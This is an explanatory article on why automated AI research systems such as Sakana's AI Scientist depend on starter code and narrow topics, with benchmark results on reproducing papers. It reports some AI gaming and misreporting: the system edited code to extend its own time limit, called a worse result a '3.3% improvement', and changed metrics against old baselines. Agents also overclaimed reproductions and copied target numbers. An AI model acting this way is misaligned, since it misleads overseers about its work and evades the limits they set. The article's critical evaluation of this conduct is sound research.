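# Limits of AI-generated research: dependence on existing code and narrow research areas

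## What an automated scientist does, and the limits reported in 2024

An automated scientist is an AI system that carries a research project from idea through experiment to written paper with little or no human help. Such systems run on large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and can write prose and code. The first complete one studied machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn from data. Experiments in that field are programs, so the whole project can take place on a computer.

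Attempts to automate discovery are much older than language models. DENDRAL, which a Stanford group began in the 1960s, helped chemists identify organic molecules from mass spectrometer readings. Lenat's *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* (1977) described the Automated Mathematician, a program that started from set theory concepts supplied by hand and followed 250 hand-written rules of thumb. Both programs searched spaces that people had built for them. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown attributed the Automated Mathematician's eventual limit to its inability to find powerful new rules for the fields it opened up.

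In August 2024 the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI, working with researchers at Oxford and the University of British Columbia, announced the AI Scientist. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu et al., 2024) presented the system as the first to cover the entire research process, at a cost of less than $15 a paper. The view that AI-generated research depends on existing code and stays within narrow areas originated with this system. Its makers reported most of the limits, and outside researchers who tried it over the following months found more.

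### The research loop

The AI Scientist is an agent, meaning a language model that acts in steps and uses tools such as a code editor, a terminal and web search. Software called a scaffold gives the model its tools, memory and instructions, and fixes the stages of the loop it works through. The model can be replaced without changing the scaffold, and Lu and colleagues ran the same scaffold with four different models.

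Every run in 2024 began with starting code, the working program that a research system receives or writes first, and then modifies. Starting code that people write for a single topic is called a template. A template-free system gets no topic-specific code from people and writes its own first program. The 2024 system used templates, but its successor was template-free.

The model started each run with a template and one or two example ideas, and proposed about fifty new ones. For each new idea, the system gave the model the archive of ideas so far, and the model wrote a proposal, then criticised and revised it over several rounds. The finished proposal contained a short description, a plan for the experiment, and the model's own scores for interest, novelty and feasibility. The system then searched Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, and discarded any idea that looked too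 close to published work.

The system turned an idea into code using Aider, an open-source coding assistant that runs on a language model, to edit the template. The unedited template supplied the baseline, which is the existing method, run under the same conditions, that researchers compare a new idea against. If the program crashed or exceeded its time limit, the system sent the error message back to Aider, which could try up to four more times to get it working. After each experiment, Aider wrote notes in the style of a laboratory journal and used the results to plan the next one, with a limit of five experiments.

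The analysis consisted of these notes and a set of graphs, which Aider made by editing a plotting script. The 2024 version could not view images, so it worked from text descriptions of its graphs. Aider then filled in a blank conference paper section by section, from introduction to conclusion. The system ran up to twenty more rounds of literature searches to write the related work section and add citations.

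In the last stage, a separate program built on OpenAI's model GPT-4o reviewed the text of the finished paper and scored it under the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Lu and colleagues tested this reviewer on 500 papers submitted to ICLR 2022, another leading conference. Its balanced accuracy, which gives accepted and rejected papers equal weight, was 65%, compared with 66% for human reviewers in an earlier NeurIPS experiment.

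In principle the process is a loop, in which reviews go back into the archive and later ideas build on earlier findings. In the reported experiments, however, Lu and colleagues generated ideas without waiting for the reviews, so that many projects could run in parallel. They saw no loss of quality, but the 2024 results therefore come from many single passes through the stages. They are weak evidence about what a system could achieve by building on its own discoveries for a long time.

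### The limits its makers and early testers reported

Sakana AI disclosed in its announcement that the system starts from "a simple initial codebase", such as an open-source program from earlier research. But it also described the system as capable of fully automatic discovery, and some readers took this literally. Beel, Kan and Baumgart, who tested the system in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (2025), had assumed that a prompt would be enough. They found that they had to write an experiment program in a special format, a plotting script and two example ideas, and concluded that this requirement "significantly limits the autonomy" of the system. Writing the template took them about 15 hours.

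Lu and colleagues also tested only three areas of machine learning: diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into data; small language models; and grokking, in which some neural networks suddenly begin to handle new examples long after memorising the old ones. All the experiments were tiny by the standards of the field. They attributed this to their computing budget and denied that it was a fundamental limit of the method. That seems a fair explanation for the size of the experiments but not for the choice of subjects, since each area had popular open-source code that the team could adapt into a template.

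Even with a template, the system often failed to carry out its ideas. The results that Lu and colleagues give for four models and three areas add up to 515 ideas that passed the novelty check, of which 317 (about 62%) got through their experiments. The rate varied widely, and Claude Sonnet 3.5, which wrote the best papers, completed 38 of 49 ideas on diffusion but only 20 of 50 on language models.

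Beel and colleagues ran twelve experiments on recommender systems with GPT-4o, and five failed because of coding errors. The trial was small, with one template and one dataset, and a third-year undergraduate did the setup. Still, the 58% success rate is not far from the 51% that the same model achieved in the makers' own tests, so the failures do not seem to result from clumsy use. *AI Scientist in Practice* (2025), a later report on the same research group's website, counted three failures in eight. It adds little independent evidence because it comes from the same group and repeats some of the same examples.

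Experiments that ran could still be wrong. In one of the trials by Beel and colleagues, the system planned to compare several values of a setting but left it fixed at 2 throughout, and it never reran the baseline. The new method then appeared to win a comparison that it could not win by design. Lu and colleagues found a paper that reported a "3.3% improvement" when the error had risen from 0.090 to 0.093. They also warned that the system ran too few experiments per idea to make fair comparisons, for instance between networks of equal size, and that incorrect implementations were hard to catch. They advised treating the system's papers as hints of promising ideas and not taking the scientific content at face value.

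Lu and colleagues noticed that different runs, and even different models, often produced very similar ideas. The literature check was poor at catching ideas that were already known. In the trial by Beel and colleagues, it passed all twelve ideas as novel, including micro-batching, a familiar technique for training a model on small portions of data at a time. *AI Agents for AI Research*, a commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, pointed out that no model's papers averaged above 4.05 in any area, on a scale where 4 means borderline reject and the average accepted paper at NeurIPS gets about 6.

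When the system's developers introduced a second version, they wrote that reliance on human-made templates had been "significantly constraining its autonomy", because someone had to write a new template for each new topic (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025). They had some reason to stress the old version's faults, since they were announcing its replacement, but their criticism agrees with the earlier findings of Beel and colleagues, who were not part of the team.

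### How far the technology had moved by December 2026

None of these failure rates describes current systems. The 2024 system depended on Aider, which at the time solved 18.9% of the problems in SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues from GitHub. The next year, Yamada and colleagues introduced a version that did not need a template. Three of its papers were submitted to an ICLR workshop, and one scored above the average threshold for acceptance. That threshold was modest, since the workshop accepted 70% of submissions. People also selected the most promising outputs at each stage, as Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*.

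The same 2026 paper has better evidence on the trend. The team kept the general design, changed the language model, and found that paper quality rose with newer models, as judged by their own automated reviewer. They also cite an estimate that the length of task AI can reliably complete doubles every seven months. At that rate, it would have grown about sixteenfold from August 2024 to December 2026. Coding agents now handle far longer tasks than Aider could, and AI systems produce research well beyond the level of that workshop paper.

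The team has stayed cautious about AI's ideas for longer than about its code. In 2024 Lu and colleagues called it an open question whether such systems could propose anything as important as the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. In 2026 they still thought it unclear how far AI could produce ideas resembling the great conceptual leaps of science. Jeff Clune, a senior author of both papers, was more confident about the long run. In Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*, he predicted a period of "slop and garbage" followed by AI systems far better at science than people.

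### Code, subject matter and speed

Three claims grew out of the 2024 reports. People tend to run them together, but they need different evidence.

The claim about dependence on code is that an automated scientist can modify a working program but cannot write a sound one from nothing. Researchers test this by withholding the existing code. In one demanding test, replication from scratch, a system must reproduce a paper's results from its text alone. It can then be hard to tell whether the new program is correct. Researchers can check its outputs against those of a reference implementation, which is a program known to be correct.

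How narrow a system's research area is depends on the subject matter as well as on code. Some areas have an evaluator, a program or procedure that scores a result automatically, such as a test suite, a proof checker, or a measurement of loss (the size of a model's errors). In these areas, a system can make progress by hill climbing, which means trying small changes and keeping those that improve the score. This kind of search tends to stay near its starting point. An open-ended research question has no fixed score to raise, and the researcher must also decide what would count as an answer. A system might write excellent code from scratch and still be of little use on such a question.

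The 2024 experiments do not clearly separate these two claims. According to Yamada and colleagues, the first version mostly proposed incremental changes to its starting code, so the template may have narrowed its ideas as well as supplying the program. But Lu and colleagues considered their grokking template better suited to open-ended analysis than the other two, which shows that starting code does not always come with a single number to improve.

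The third claim, that there is a ceiling on how much automated research can speed up discovery, is an inference from the other two. If people must write new code for every topic, and few topics qualify, then producing papers quickly in those topics does little to speed up science elsewhere. In their trial, Beel and colleagues spent 25 hours of human work on seven papers, excluding installation, and 15 of those hours went on the template. They estimated that the system was 3 to 11 times faster than a human researcher producing work of similarly low quality. Because a new topic would have needed a new template, another paper on the same topic would have taken less human work.

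Systems that write their own starting code save people the time of writing it, but the limit remains if other tasks still take up people's time. In the trial, people spent the other ten hours thinking up the example ideas, reviewing outputs and refining results.

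## What the starting code supplies

The AI Scientist of 2024 came with three templates, one for each of its research areas. Each template was a small research project for which the developers had already chosen the data, the model and the measure of success, and written a working program.

Lu and colleagues instruct users that a template must contain a file for the experiment, another for drawing the graphs, separate files that describe the topic and list example ideas, and a folder with a blank paper that already includes some citations. Before the system starts, the user runs the unedited program once to produce the baseline. The template files are small. In a copy that the user pradachan posted on Hugging Face as *AI-Scientist*, the diffusion experiment is 10.6 kilobytes and the plotting script is 3 kilobytes.

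### The three templates

Lu and colleagues adapted all three templates from open-source programs.

| | 2D diffusion | NanoGPT | Grokking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | tiny-diffusion | NanoGPT | Two open-source versions of the original grokking experiment |
| Data | Points in a plane that form a circle, a line, two moons or a dinosaur | The works of Shakespeare and two other text collections, enwik8 and text8 | Four sets of arithmetic problems that the program generates |
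| Model | Small network that removes noise from points | Small transformer that predicts the next character | Small transformer that predicts the answer |
| Metric | Estimated KL divergence | Loss on text kept out of training | Loss, and training steps needed for perfect accuracy on new problems |
| Graphs | Generated points, training loss | Training curves | Training and validation curves |

The network in a diffusion model learns by predicting the noise added to real data, and it generates new data by removing noise step by step. KL divergence measures how much the generated points, as a group, differ from the real ones, so lower is better and zero is a perfect match. Researchers have studied diffusion much less on points in a plane than on images, and Lu and colleagues thought this left room for new ideas.

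Language modelling left less room for improvement because researchers had already optimised it heavily, and the system had difficulty beating the baseline. Some of its apparent successes came from edits that let the model see later text, which lowers the error without improving the model. The template supplied a sound metric, but Aider, the coding assistant, could edit the experiment in ways that made the metric meaningless.

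The grokking template uses modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Lu and colleagues forgot to create the results folder in the template, and in every run that produced a paper, the AI first found and fixed this mistake.

### How a template prevents mistakes

A researcher who starts without data must find some, load it and divide it into parts for training and testing. A mistake in the division can let a model train on its own test questions. The 2024 system could not download datasets, so it depended on people for this step.

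Choosing a model also means choosing many settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how much a network changes at each training step. If a new model with untested settings performs badly, it is hard to tell whether the idea or the settings caused the problem. The templates came with settings that already worked, and Lu and colleagues had done some extra tuning on the diffusion template.

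The baseline run gives the system a result to improve on. It also shows that the program worked before the system edited it, so a later crash almost certainly comes from the system's edit. Under the system's instructions, Aider did not need to rerun the baseline. Skipping the rerun saves time, but it is safe only if the edit does not change how results are measured. Lu and colleagues found that the system sometimes changed a metric and still compared the new result with the old baseline. The same instruction may help explain the missing baseline run in the trial by Beel and colleagues.

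People had also chosen experiments that finish quickly. The Shakespeare model trains within a few minutes, and the diffusion baseline took about 37 seconds per dataset. The system allowed two hours for each experiment, which left time to repair a crashed program and run it again. A batch of about fifty ideas took around 12 hours on eight high-end graphics processors. The system was poor at judging the size of an experiment on its own. When its experiments ran over the time limit, it sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster.

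The starting code's metric and graphs determine what counts as a result. With the diffusion template, the system could check whether KL divergence had gone down without first working out how to compare two clouds of points. The plotting script provided standard graphs, although the system often added new ones and sometimes new metrics.

### How a template fixes the topic

Lu and colleagues described the system as "free to explore any possible research direction" from its template, but their instructions to it were narrower. They gave it the full experiment program and asked for ideas "you can feasibly investigate with the code provided", using no other resources or datasets. They also asked it to outline each experiment, for example by saying which functions to add or modify.

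The resulting ideas read like edits to a program. In the list stored with the diffusion template on Hugging Face, at least sixteen ideas begin with the words "Modify the existing code", and five more begin by naming the part of the program that controls the noise. The list is weak evidence about what the language model could have proposed, since the instructions asked for ideas of this kind, but it does show that the choice of template largely determined the research topic.

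Some ideas departed further from the starting code. One grokking proposal would have compared the transformer with two other types of network, but the arithmetic problems were the same, and so was the research question of when sudden generalisation occurs.

Takagi, in *Controlled Experiments as a Comparison Between Base and Derived Classes*, described this as a trade-off. A specific template helps a model write complex experiments, but a template for image classification would not help in a study of prompts for text generation, and might even bias the code. Takagi proposed a more general template that contains only the usual steps of a machine learning experiment, and supported the proposal with a few examples but no systematic test. The successor to the AI Scientist went further and used no template.

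### One run from idea to result

Lu and colleagues chose "Adaptive Dual-Scale Denoising" as their case study. The system wrote this paper with Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the diffusion template.

In the template, a single network receives a noisy point and the current time step, and predicts the noise. The system proposed to replace it with two networks side by side. A "global" branch would receive the original point and capture the overall shape of the data. A "local" branch would receive an upscaled version, with four numbers instead of two, and capture the fine detail. A small extra network would decide how much each branch counts at each step:

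*predicted noise* = *w*₁(*t*) · *global*(*x*, *t*) + *w*₂(*t*) · *local*(*x*′, *t*)

Here *x* is the noisy point, *x*′ is its upscaled version, *t* is the time step, and the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ always add up to 1. In its plan, the system specified which part of the template to modify and proposed comparing the result with the baseline on all four datasets. It rated its idea 9 out of 10 for interest and 8 for novelty.

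Aider made both branches by copying the template network's layout, then added the weighting network. The edited section of code grew from 19 lines to 55. The datasets, training objective and metric stayed the same.

The code contained an error that undermined the idea. In the paper, the system described a local branch that received four numbers, produced by upscaling the two coordinates. The program passed that branch only the first two of the four, each just a weighted sum of the original coordinates plus a constant. The template's layout probably contributed to the mistake. The template had two input encoders, one for each coordinate, and Aider reused the pair for the local branch. The faulty program ran normally, so the system had no error message to act on.

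KL divergence still improved on three of the four datasets. It fell by 12.8% on the dinosaur (from 0.989 to 0.862), 5.0% on the line and 2.5% on the circle. It rose slightly on the moons, a result the system reported as a "3.3% improvement".

Other results in the same paper make the gain on the dinosaur less convincing. The system had also tried a simpler version that always weighted both branches equally. It scored 0.820 on the dinosaur, better than the final method, but did worse than the baseline on the other three datasets. The first version with adaptive weights scored 0.871 on the dinosaur, but a later run, which the system described as an analysis of those weights, scored 1.034. If both runs used the same method, chance variation was larger than the improvement over the baseline.

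The comparison also did not control for model size. The new model had two networks instead of one, and training took about 75 seconds instead of 37. Larger models often do better whatever their design. To rule this out, the system needed a second baseline, a single network of about the same total size, which the template did not include.

Lu and colleagues doubted the system's explanation of why the method worked. They saw no clear reason why one branch should specialise in overall shape and the other in detail, since the upscaling was just one more simple layer. They thought the program resembled a mixture of experts, a common design in which one network sets how much each of several others contributes. The weights changed during denoising, so the branches may have learned different jobs, but Lu and colleagues thought this needed more rigorous study. They compared the system to an early-stage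 researcher who can carry out an idea competently without fully understanding why it succeeds.

The system's automated reviewer gave the paper a score of 5 and recommended rejection. It asked for more detail about the upscaling but did not find the error. It also criticised the use of simple two-dimensional data, which people had chosen when they wrote the template.

### How many ideas became papers

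The table gives the 2024 results for the two language models that wrote the best papers.

| Template | Model | Ideas | Passed novelty check | Passed experiments | Papers | Mean score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 51 | 49 | 38 | 38 | 3.82 | 6 |
| Diffusion | GPT-4o | 51 | 41 | 17 | 16 | 3.70 | 5 |
| Language modelling | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 52 | 50 | 20 | 20 | 4.05 | 5 |
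| Language modelling | GPT-4o | 52 | 44 | 30 | 16 | 3.25 | 5 |
| Grokking | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 51 | 47 | 25 | 25 | 3.44 | 5 |
| Grokking | GPT-4o | 51 | 51 | 22 | 13 | 2.92 | 3 |

Claude Sonnet 3.5 turned 83 of its 154 ideas (54%) into papers. The novelty check removed eight ideas, and the other 63 failed at the experiment stage, where the system had to edit a working program. GPT-4o produced 45 papers from the same number of ideas (29%). Of its ideas, 67 failed at the experiment stage and another 24 failed at the writing stage, often because the model made errors in LaTeX, the papers' typesetting language.

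Even with templates of working code, the 2024 system often had ideas that were too difficult for it to implement, Lu and colleagues explained. The figures cannot show how much the templates helped, because the team did not run the same system without them.

Completion rates are also a poor guide to a model's quality, since each model worked on its own ideas and could finish more of them by proposing easier ones. Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, completed 30 grokking papers, five more than Claude, but Llama's papers received an average score of 2.00, which means strong reject.

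### An independent test with a new template

Beel and colleagues tried the system on a topic its makers had not prepared. They chose "green" recommender systems, which aim to suggest films or other products while using less energy.

The template trained FunkSVD, a simple method that uses people's past ratings to predict how they will rate other films. It used MovieLens-100k, a standard collection of film ratings, and measured the average size of the prediction errors. The experiments were light enough to run without a graphics processor, and the language model cost $42 for the whole trial.

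The researchers supplied two example ideas and the system added ten. Both human ideas ran, so all five failures were among the system's ten. The sample is too small to show whether the human ideas were easier. In the failed cases, Aider often cycled through faulty versions of the same code.

Beel and colleagues also measured how much the system changed their template program, which was 6,260 characters long. In the seven experiments that ran, the first round of edits added 529 characters on average, or about 8%. The next four rounds added averages of 118, 83, 66 and 21. By the end, the average program was about 13% longer than the template. In four of the seven experiments, the program's length changed by no more than four characters after the first round.

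They concluded that the system reworked its template and did not devise new methods. Their measure is crude because it counts only the net change in length, so replacing a line with another of the same length or changing a setting from 2 to 3 counts as zero. Some good ideas also need very little code, and Lu and colleagues reported graphs that required large changes to the template. The near-zero changes still suggest that in several experiments the system spent its later rounds adjusting settings or doing very little.

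Some of the errors arose where the template left a decision open. The aim was to save energy, but the template measured accuracy, so the system had to work out how to demonstrate a saving. In one paper it claimed success because accuracy had improved and training time had fallen from 116 to 115 seconds, even though memory use had gone up. It did not consider whether a one-second difference was meaningful.

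The automated reviewer recommended rejecting all seven papers. It often objected that the research relied on a single small dataset. Beel and colleagues agreed but attributed this to their own template, which contained only that dataset. They thought the system would probably have used more datasets if they had supplied them.

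## How success falls as less code is provided

Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing systems, to measure how much research agents depend on existing code. In CORE-Bench, an agent receives a paper's complete code and has to run it. In AutoExperiment, it receives working code with some functions deleted. RECLAIM includes some papers whose authors released everything and others whose authors released no code. In PaperBench, the agent may not use the authors' code.

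The four sets of scores cannot be combined into a single curve because each team tested different models, in different years, and measured success differently. Comparisons within a benchmark are more reliable because the same agents attempted tasks with more and with less code.

### Rerunning released code

Siegel and colleagues introduced CORE-Bench in 2024, with papers from computer science, medicine and the social sciences. At the hardest level, the agent gets code that is known to run, the data and a short instruction file. It must install the right software, find and run the right scripts, and answer questions about the output.

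When agents began to score close to 100%, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues read logs of the agents' work to check whether the scores were genuine (*Life After Benchmark Saturation*, 2026). They found errors in 15 tasks, including wrong reference answers, and shortcuts in 20, such as a stored file from which an agent could read the result without running anything. They corrected or removed these tasks and added ten new ones, for a total of 39. Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39, and several other agents solved 38. With so few tasks, a perfect score is statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 91%.

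Success depended heavily on the scaffold. GPT-5.4 solved 95% of the tasks with Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding tool, but only 51% with CORE-Agent, the scaffold that Opus 4.6 used for its perfect score. Scores stayed high in new subjects. On 19 further tasks, mostly from physics, engineering and economics, twelve versions of the Codex agent scored between 84% and 100%.

Outside a benchmark, nobody has checked in advance that the code runs. Nadgir and colleagues therefore ran a small experiment on 20 machine learning and social science papers, which did not have to be known to be reproducible. Five team members tried to reproduce the results, sometimes alone and sometimes with an agent. Apart from some routine setup, the agent did all the work in 19 of the 25 joint sessions, and people working alone took about twice as long. The team had no verified answers for comparison, so the experiment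 is better evidence about speed than accuracy.

In the benchmark logs, agents that found the cause of a problem and repaired it succeeded in 95% of 269 cases, while agents that abandoned the original program and wrote their own succeeded in 68% of 59 cases. The gap was about the same on the 26 tasks where both approaches occurred, so differences between tasks do not fully explain it. The comparison may still exaggerate how much rewriting lowers success, because an agent is more likely to start again after its repairs have failed.

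### Deleting functions from working code

In *From Reproduction to Replication*, Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025) directly varied the amount of code provided. For AutoExperiment, they chose four machine learning papers that other researchers had already replicated and identified 85 functions that the experiments needed to run. These functions, which are named blocks of code that each do one job, averaged 26 lines.

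In each task, the contents of one or more functions were replaced with an error message. The agent received the rest of the code, the command that runs the experiment, and the paper with all its numerical results removed. It had to write the missing functions, run the experiments and report the results. It passed only if every result was within 5% of what the original code produced.

The last column of the table shows the pass rate to expect with two functions missing if each were an independent hurdle.

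| Model | One function removed | Two removed | Two removed, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.5% | 9.6% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4o | 35.3% | 8.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.8% | 9.6% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27.1% | 2.1% | 7.3% |

If an agent writes one function correctly with probability *p*, and success on one function does not affect success on another, it writes *n* functions correctly with probability *pⁿ*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate for one function was 36.5%, so its rate would be about 13% for two functions and 0.6% for five. Compounding alone is therefore enough to explain why most models were close to zero at five functions.

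With two functions missing, all four models did worse than expected if success on each function were independent, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet came very close. The true shortfall may be larger than the table shows, because all the deleted functions in a task come from the same paper and some papers are probably easier than others. Suppose an agent passed 60% of single-function tasks on half the papers and 13% on the other half. Its average would still be 36.5%, but it would pass about 19% of the two-function tasks, because its successes would be concentrated in the easy papers.

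A steeper fall could have several causes. When one function is missing, a wrong result points to that function, but when two are missing, the agent has to work out which one is at fault. If the two functions need to work together, the agent can also misjudge what one should pass to the other. The test conditions also got harder, because the average task grew from about six experiments to nearly nine while the limits stayed at 50 actions, 30 minutes and one dollar of model use.

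The gap between 13.3% and 9.6% could also be due to chance. Kim and colleagues used at most 100 tasks at each level, so the gap amounts to about four tasks. The four models attempted the same kind of task from the same four papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four separate experiments would be. The results clearly show a sharp fall, but they only suggest that it is sharper than compounding would produce.

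When one function was deleted, agents often did fairly well without the paper, presumably because they could infer what it did from the surrounding code. The paper became more important as more functions were deleted.

All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, so their pass rates are out of date. The compounding still applies, however, so a moderate gain in reliability on small pieces of code can produce a large gain on whole programs. An agent that writes each function correctly 95% of the time would complete five functions in 77% of attempts and twenty in 36%. At 99%, it would complete twenty in 82%.

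### Papers with and without released code

People decided which code to delete in AutoExperiment. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, instead used whatever the authors of real papers had released. Their benchmark, published in September 2026, contains 100 papers from the NeurIPS 2025 conference in three tiers:

- **Run** (34 papers): the authors released their code, data and weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. The agent only has to run or evaluate the model.
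- **Retrain** (33 papers): the weights are missing, so the agent must train the model first.
- **Reimplement** (33 papers): the code is missing, so the agent must write it from the paper. The data are public.

For each paper, the team fixed one result in advance, choosing the experiment that needed the least compute while still supporting the main claim. In one case the target was 79.42% accuracy at classifying satellite images. A measured value usually had to come within 5% of the target, unless the paper stated its own tolerance. For some papers the agent had to beat a baseline or reach a threshold instead. The agent knew the target number but had to work out the experimental settings from the paper. It had up to 8, 32 or 96 hours on an H100, a high-end graphics processor.

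The agents knew the answer they were supposed to get, so the grader had to check where each number came from. Claude Sonnet 5 graded every run by reading its logs and saved outputs and, where necessary, recalculating the results. It scored each run from 0 to 10, and 8 or more counted as a reproduction. Serious violations, such as copying a number from the paper, reduced the score to zero in 53 runs. Three people also graded the runs without seeing the model's scores. The model's verdicts on which runs were reproductions matched theirs with an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 means perfect agreement.

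The agents claimed 128 successful reproductions, but the grader confirmed only 73. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was an exception, claiming 19 when the grader credited it with 27.

| Agent | Run | Retrain | Reimplement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% | 27% | 12% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 26% | 27% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 15% | 18% | 6% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 9% | 15% | 6% |
| All four together | 23% | 22% | 10% |

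Salunkhe and colleagues summarise the results by the best rate in each tier: 41%, 27% and 15%. These figures mix two agents, since DeepSeek was best with code and Muse Spark was best without it. They also suggest a steady decline that only DeepSeek shows. For the four agents combined, missing weights made almost no difference, while missing code cut the success rate by more than half.

#### How the runs failed

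Agents rarely failed because they ran out of computing time. Failed attempts used an average of 29% of their budget. On the 12 papers with the largest budgets, agents used only 6% of the time available and reproduced one result in 48 attempts.

The team used a language model to sort the runs by their main failure. In 76 of the 400 runs, the agent ran a faithful version of the experiment but missed the target. Nobody repeated these experiments by hand on the same computers, so some of the misses may come from chance, different hardware or errors in the papers.

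The most common clear mistake was that the agent implemented the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. This happened in 63 attempts, more than half of them in the Reimplement tier. In another 46 attempts the agent ran the wrong experiment, and in 38 it tested the wrong released file. Other attempts failed to install the software, crashed before producing a number, or never started an experiment.

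Successful agents ran the authors' main program in at least 58 of the 73 reproductions. When they had to rebuild something, they checked it against a value in the paper before spending computing time on it.

#### Is missing code the cause?

Each tier contains different papers, so the difference in success between tiers might come from the papers themselves. For example, the Reimplement papers needed more computing, and across all tiers combined, agents did worse on papers that needed more computing. Of the 12 papers in the group that needed the most, eight had no code and none were in the Run tier.

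With that group left out, agents reproduced 12% or 13% of results in the Reimplement tier, compared with 23% in Run and 24% or 25% in Retrain. Some figures are uncertain because the published totals do not show which tier the group's one success belongs to. The gap becomes only slightly smaller, so computing cost explains little of it.

Other differences are harder to rule out. Papers without released code may also describe their methods less fully, or study methods that are harder to implement. Released code may have been in some models' training data, which would raise their scores in the other two tiers. AutoExperiment avoids differences between papers by deleting code from the same papers, and scores still fell as code was removed. This makes it more likely that missing code is one cause of the lower scores in RECLAIM.

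The success rates in RECLAIM are a poor estimate of what the best systems could do in September 2026. RECLAIM left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, gave every agent the same simple scaffold, and allowed one attempt per paper. The CORE-Bench results suggest that stronger models and better scaffolds would do much better with released code, although the CORE-Bench papers were also known to be reproducible.

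Among these four agents, the stronger ones did not have a narrower gap between the tiers. DeepSeek reproduced 34% of the papers with code and 12% of those without, while MiniMax, the weakest agent, reproduced 12% and 6%. The numbers are small, though, and a much stronger model might narrow the gap.

#### How many papers release code

For most papers at NeurIPS, a leading conference, an agent could start from released code. To build the benchmark, Salunkhe and colleagues used a language model to search for released material from a random sample of NeurIPS papers, and it completed its checks on 687 of them. About a third had released code, data and weights, and another 44% had code and data but no weights. Only 13% had public data and no code. The rest had no experiments or depended on unavailable material.

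People checked only the sampled papers that went into the benchmark, so these shares are approximate. An earlier count found a GitHub link in the abstracts of only 19.5% of papers at three 2024 conferences. That count misses code that authors link in the body of the paper or include in a supplement.

### Replicating a paper without its code

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can replicate papers from scratch. The benchmark uses 20 highly rated papers from ICML 2024, another leading machine learning conference. The agent receives the paper and some clarifications from its authors. It may search the web but may not look at the authors' code or other replications. It must write a complete program with a single script that runs all the experiments.

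After the agent finishes, the testers run this script on a fresh computer so they can tell real results from numbers the agent wrote into the program. A language model then grades the work against a detailed checklist, which the team wrote with one of the paper's authors. The 20 checklists contain 8,316 items of three kinds: whether the code for a step appears correct, whether that step ran, and whether the result matches the paper. The replication score is a weighted average of all the items, so an agent can earn partial credit.

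In the first tests, in April 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest in the main setup, at 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%. Most models stopped early because they believed they had finished or had met a problem they could not solve. When the team removed the option to stop and told the model to work in small steps, o1's score rose to 24.4%.

The team also recruited eight people who had, or were studying for, a doctorate in machine learning. On three of the papers, their best attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1. The model was ahead at first because it wrote a lot of code quickly, but its score hardly rose after the first hour. The people took longer to get started and overtook it after about a day.

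#### Written code and working experiments

Scores for writing code and for getting results from it differ greatly, but the overall scores don't show this. The table gives the percentage of available credit earned for each kind of item.

| | Papers | Code written | Experiments run | Results matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| o1, 12 hours | 20 | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
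| o1, 36 hours | 20 | 42.4% | 7.4% | 1.4% |
| People, best of three attempts | 3 | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% |

Nearly all of Claude's 21.0% score came from code that looked right to the grader, but its programs produced hardly any of the papers' results. Part of this gap comes from the test format, because one early crash in the script can lose the credit for every later experiment. Many of the scripts also did very little, and the average run lasted five and a half minutes of the 12 hours allowed.

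People lost much of their credit in the same way. Their result match score was 8.9% after 48 hours, which suggests that the task is extremely hard and that a low score alone does not show a weakness specific to AI.

Because the full test is expensive, Starace and colleagues also released a cheaper version, PaperBench Code-Dev, which grades the written code without running it. They described it as a less robust measure, and for o1 the correlation between scores on the two versions was only 0.48. The automated grader is also weakest on written code, where its F1 score against human graders was 0.72, compared with 0.94 on matching results.

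#### DeepCode and the human experts

Scores on the cheaper version rose quickly. The best score in the original tests was 43.3%. *DeepCode* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) described a system from the University of Hong Kong that scored 73.5% across all 20 papers in December 2025.

DeepCode first turns the paper into a plan that lists every file, what each part should do, and the order in which to write the files. It then writes one file at a time. To keep the parts consistent without rereading the whole program, it stores a short summary of each finished file and looks up the summaries it needs. Finally, it runs the program on test data and fixes any errors.

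Both the model and the scaffold contributed to the improvement. On five of the papers, DeepCode averaged 85% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the same model averaged 59% in Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding tool. Li and colleagues also ran DeepCode with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 48% to 57% on three papers, compared with 72% to 82% for Sonnet 4.5.

DeepCode can also search for related public code, but not the code for the paper itself. This improved the results of a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, by up to 70% in relative terms, but made almost no difference to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Li and colleagues think the larger model had already learned the usual ways of writing such programs. If so, even an agent that starts with an empty folder relies on the existing code it was trained on.

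Li and colleagues reported that DeepCode surpassed human experts. On the three papers that people had attempted, it averaged 75.9%, with a margin of error of 4.5 points, compared with 72.4% for the humans. The difference is smaller than the margin of error and is based on three papers. However, the comparison favored the humans in one way, because it set DeepCode's average against the best of three human attempts.

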